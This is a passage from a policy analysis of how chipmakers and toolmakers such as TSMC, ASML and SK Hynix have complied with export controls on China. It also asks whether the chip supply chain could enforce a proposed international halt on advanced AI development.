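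The problem with this argument is that it would let Nvidia sell in China while ASML gives up its sales there. This difference in treatment, like the US government's share of the revenue, also fits Christophe Fouquet's complaint that American demands increasingly have economic motives. Nvidia's $2.4 billion quarter would come to $9.6 billion over a year, close to everything ASML earns in China. The United States has told its allies that it wants to slow China's AI development, but a finished H200 helps a Chinese AI company sooner than a new scanner does.

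Congress has been more consistent than the administration, but allies have to deal with the administration because it issues the licences. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block AI chip exports (Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026)), and in April it advanced the MATCH Act.

American reversals also affect the five firms differently. Approving the H200 creates business for companies in Taiwan and South Korea. TSMC makes the chip, and each one carries six stacks of HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, so 880,000 approved chips would need about 5.3 million stacks. ASML and Tokyo Electron gain only indirectly, if their customers expand.

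No ally seems to have relaxed its controls in response. But the Netherlands and Japan last added chipmaking tools to their controls in April and May 2025, just before Washington allowed H20 sales to China to resume. Neither government has attributed the lack of further additions to the American reversal, and the MATCH Act gives both another reason to wait. In return for the next restriction, an ally could reasonably ask Washington to promise, for example, not to license comparable American sales without consulting it. The administration would find that promise hard to make while it uses export controls to bargain with Beijing.

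### Why the firms comply

The table sets six explanations against the record since 2019.

| Explanation | What it explains | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on US technology | TSMC dropping Huawei in 2020 | ASML and Tokyo Electron servicing advanced Chinese plants |
| Their own government's law | ASML's limits on EUV and DUV sales; Tokyo Electron's since 2023 | Tokyo Electron's promise in 2019; TSMC dropping Huawei |
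| Fear of US penalties | TSMC's extra caution in November 2026 | The Dutch decision on EUV, which no US rule required |
| The US market | TSMC, with about 75 percent of its 2025 revenue from North American customers | ASML and Tokyo Electron, which sell more in China than in the US |
| Shared security concerns | Taiwan's laws on chipmaking know-how; part of the Dutch and Japanese controls | Samsung selling HBM to China until the December 2024 rule |
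| Size of the China business | ASML's lobbying; heavy sales before deadlines | Tokyo Electron being more accommodating than ASML, despite a larger Chinese share |

Chip firms' fear of US penalties is tied to their dependence on American parts. TSMC could afford a $1 billion fine, but it could not run its plants for long without those parts. This leverage has been much more effective at getting firms to follow rules than to agree to requests. Although Samsung and SK Hynix relied on temporary American permissions in 2023, neither promised not to pursue Micron's Chinese customers.

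Domestic law best explains how the two toolmakers have behaved, but that mostly shifts the question to why their governments adopted the controls. Both governments acted from some mixture of American pressure and their own security concerns. The pressure is easier to document, particularly in the EUV case. But Japan has kept its controls through a year of Chinese economic measures, which is hard to attribute to American pressure alone.

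The size of a company's China business is a poor predictor of whether it will obey export controls. ASML and Tokyo Electron each earned more than a third of their revenue in China in 2024, and neither has openly defied a rule. The size of that business better predicts how close to the legal limit a company will sell and how hard it will argue against moving that limit. The Sophgo case fits none of the six explanations, because TSMC had every reason to comply and still supplied Huawei.

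These differences matter most if Washington makes another deal with Beijing. If it dropped its controls on HBM, Samsung and SK Hynix could start selling to most Chinese customers almost immediately, because South Korea has no comparable rule. ASML would still need a Dutch licence to sell an immersion scanner, and Tokyo Electron would need a Japanese licence to sell a listed etcher. The Dutch and Japanese governments would then have to decide whether to keep refusing sales that the United States no longer opposed.

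## Whether the coalition could enforce limits on AI development

The existing controls aim to keep advanced chips from China, while customers elsewhere buy as many as they can get. Some AI safety researchers want to use the same supply chain to limit AI development everywhere, including in the United States. The idea comes from earlier work on governing AI through computing power, notably a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues. They pointed out that chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical objects that only a few companies can make.

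### What the proposals would require

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, fears that AI much smarter than humans would cause human extinction. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. It would also ban keeping more AI chips than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored facility.

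Chip plants would stay open under this agreement, but inspectors would monitor them. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a closely related draft treaty, suggests monitoring HBM production, processor dies, packaging, testing, server assembly and EUV machines first. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix would therefore have to account for AI parts from the factory onwards. Toolmakers could sell only to member countries and would face stricter rules than chipmakers, because their machines stay useful for much longer than chips. If monitoring proved infeasible, the fallback would be a ban on all new AI chips.

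In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) advocates a "hardwired pause", under which plants would stop making chips that can train AI models and switch to chips that can only run approved ones. Foundries would have to refuse every other AI design. Memory makers could probably keep selling HBM, since running a large model also takes fast memory. Krueger also wants the new chips to replace existing ones, which would bring all five firms a lot of work.

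The forum post *We need a hardware moratorium now* proposes the blunter step of stopping all production and sales of new AI processors. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists ways to monitor chip plants during a halt, such as inspecting them for unauthorised designs or confirming from satellite images and electricity use that they have shut down.

### Denying a rival and limiting everyone

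The "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is much closer to present policy. Its members would withhold the best chips and the tools for making them from non-member countries, especially China, so the five firms would be doing more of what they already do.

The MIRI agreement would reverse part of current policy, because China would be a founding member. The related treaty includes a presumption of approval for AI chip sales between members and also allows them to sell each other chipmaking equipment, but with more caution. The Dutch government could end up considering an EUV licence for China while American customers faced new limits.

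So far, the firms could give up Chinese sales because other customers were buying more, as happened when TSMC lost Huawei. A limit on AI development would hit those other customers. *Measured from the feed* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took about 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies, so memory and packaging suppliers would be hurt first.

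Parts of the firms' record would still help predict how they would respond to limits on AI development. They obey clear legal requirements, usually at the last permitted moment and after a rush of sales, and rarely hold back unless the law requires it. The Sophgo case also suggests that disguised chip orders would get through. But the firms' dependence on the American market, which now gives TSMC a reason to obey Washington, would give them a reason to resist a limit on American customers. A firm's share of sales in China would also be a poor measure of what it would lose under such a limit.

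### A halt to new AI chips

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 the governments of the United States, China, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan announce a halt. From 1 July, nobody may start making data-centre processors with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, or high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for them. Phone, PC and car chips are exempt.

American export law could only partly enforce limits on AI development. BIS's rules cover goods that leave the United States or move between foreign countries, so BIS could stop TSMC from sending an Nvidia processor from Taiwan to Malaysia. Sending the same processor to a data centre in Texas is neither an export nor a re-export, so the rules don't cover it. Congress would probably have to pass a law against making and importing the chips. BIS could also threaten to withhold American machine parts from TSMC, but it would look odd to punish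 a Taiwanese company for supplying American companies that were breaking no law.

No government has written rules for such a halt, so the legal duties in the table are guesses based on existing law.

| | Likely legal duty | Main loss | Means of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Dutch licences, with refusals for AI chip plants | EUV orders | Delivering its backlog; arguing that machines are for phone chips |
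| Tokyo Electron | Japanese licences for listed tools; new rules for the rest | Orders from memory and logic plants | Shipping unlisted tools |
| SK Hynix | New Korean rules or a wider US direct product rule | HBM sales | Building up HBM stocks before July |
| Samsung | The same, for both HBM and its foundry | HBM and some foundry orders | The same, and disputes over which designs count |
| TSMC | New Taiwanese rules at home; US law in Arizona | AI processors and advanced packaging | Starting as many wafers as possible before July |

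The Dutch and Japanese governments could act soonest because their licence requirements already apply to exports to friendly countries. But a Dutch minister would have to explain why an EUV machine for Taiwan threatened public security when it could also print phone chips. Taiwan is much less prepared. The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported in June that unauthorised exports of AI chips to China were not a crime there. Taiwan's leaders were already uncomfortable about restricting sales to China alone, because the chip industry had made the island's stock market the world's fifth largest.

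Limits on AI development would put at risk mainly the revenue TSMC earns from AI accelerators. TSMC told investors that these accounted for a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue, or around $22 billion, and the figure is very likely higher now. Nodes of 7 nanometres and below brought in far more, 74 percent of its 2025 wafer revenue according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), but phones and PCs use those nodes too. If AI chip orders fell, TSMC could offer the spare logic capacity to phone and PC designers, but its advanced packaging lines would have few other customers.

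SK Hynix and Samsung could switch their HBM lines to ordinary DRAM, though not without consequences. If a quarter of a company's DRAM wafers now go into HBM, switching them all would raise its output of ordinary DRAM by a third:

25 / 75 = 0.33

If both companies did this, prices would probably fall sharply. Samsung would recover a little of the loss because its phone business buys memory, but SK Hynix has no phone business.

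ASML and Tokyo Electron could lose more than AI's share of chip production suggests, since chipmakers buy many of their machines to expand. Suppose AI takes 12 percent of advanced logic capacity and all other demand grows by 5 percent a year. After a halt, the other customers would need about two and a half years to fill the empty capacity:

0.88 × 1.05^2.6 ≈ 1

Logic plants would still buy parts and tools for new nodes but would have little reason to expand during that time. Sales to China might then matter more to ASML than they do now.

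The halt would also take effect slowly. If plants were allowed to finish chips already in production, as TSMC was in 2020, the last AI processors would leave the plants up to six months after the July deadline, around the end of 2027. Customers would also order as many chips as they could in the four months before the deadline.

China's participation matters because the five firms cannot stop SMIC from making Huawei's processors on the machines it already has. If China stayed out, SMIC would gain on TSMC for as long as the halt lasted.

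### Chips already installed

A halt to production would leave every existing AI processor working. The firms have little influence over these chips, because a processor can run for years without anything from TSMC, whereas a lithography scanner eventually needs parts from ASML. Data centres often retire processors because newer ones are cheaper to run, so during a halt they would keep the old ones longer.

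Governments would first have to find the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI identified the buildings for only 15 percent, though it was looking only for large sites. Governments could do better with sales records and inspections. Krueger estimates that they could locate and govern more than 99.9 percent of the chips, but missing even 0.1 percent of 20.2 million would still leave about 20,000 chips.

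Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Assuming that training achieves 40 percent of that, a hidden cluster of 10,000 would reach MIRI's limit in:

10²⁴ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 250,000 seconds

That is about three days. Most models of that size would not be dangerous today, but better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²² in three years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict AI research, which the five chip firms cannot help enforce.

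### Why a halt might be enforceable

There is a strong case that limits on new chips could be enforced. Koopmanschap and Barten think countries could halt production today, because there are only a handful of advanced fabs, packaging plants, HBM makers and EUV suppliers, and a secret fab could not yet make frontier AI chips. Barnett agrees that tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding old ones. *AI breakout time*, a post arguing for a pause, adds that a $400 million machine is easier to trace than a $40,000 purchase.

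As in the earlier calculation on suppliers, one firm that refuses at the right stage can make up for several unreliable firms elsewhere. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, fabs and cloud access would not need every country to join.

A general halt would also address the allies' complaint about fairness, because no supplier, American or foreign, could legally take the AI sales another gave up. A government that tried to restart production alone would still need Dutch, Japanese and American parts to keep its plants running.

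### Why the coalition might not hold

This coalition has relied on American pressure, and the American government does not want a halt. In September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development, President Trump called the push a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). European governments said halting AI was not an option. Even Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants Washington to hold firm on export controls while it seeks safety agreements with Beijing (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

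The US government can restrain an American AI company when it chooses to. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* describes how the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. But the models were back by 1 July, and losing one company's best models for a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than halting chip production indefinitely.

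The politics could change. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Senator Bernie Sanders' office announced a bill in September to pause advanced AI development in the United States and seek international agreements. Krueger, who runs an advocacy group, interprets November's midterm elections as a demand for these measures, though many of those votes were about data centres.

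Even with a willing president, the coalition would be under more strain each year. As demand for processors grew, existing ones would become more valuable and the reward for making new ones would increase. TSMC's plants and engineers would still be there, so a government that left the coalition could restart production far sooner than it could build a chip industry from scratch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that shared export controls are hard to protect against a member that later decides to break them.

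Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are the coalition's main weaknesses. The firms would probably stop making AI chips within a year if all four governments and Washington ordered them to, but getting all five to give that order would be harder. Washington would have to impose limits on Nvidia and its American customers first, because after the H200 approvals neither The Hague nor Taipei has much reason to act before it does.
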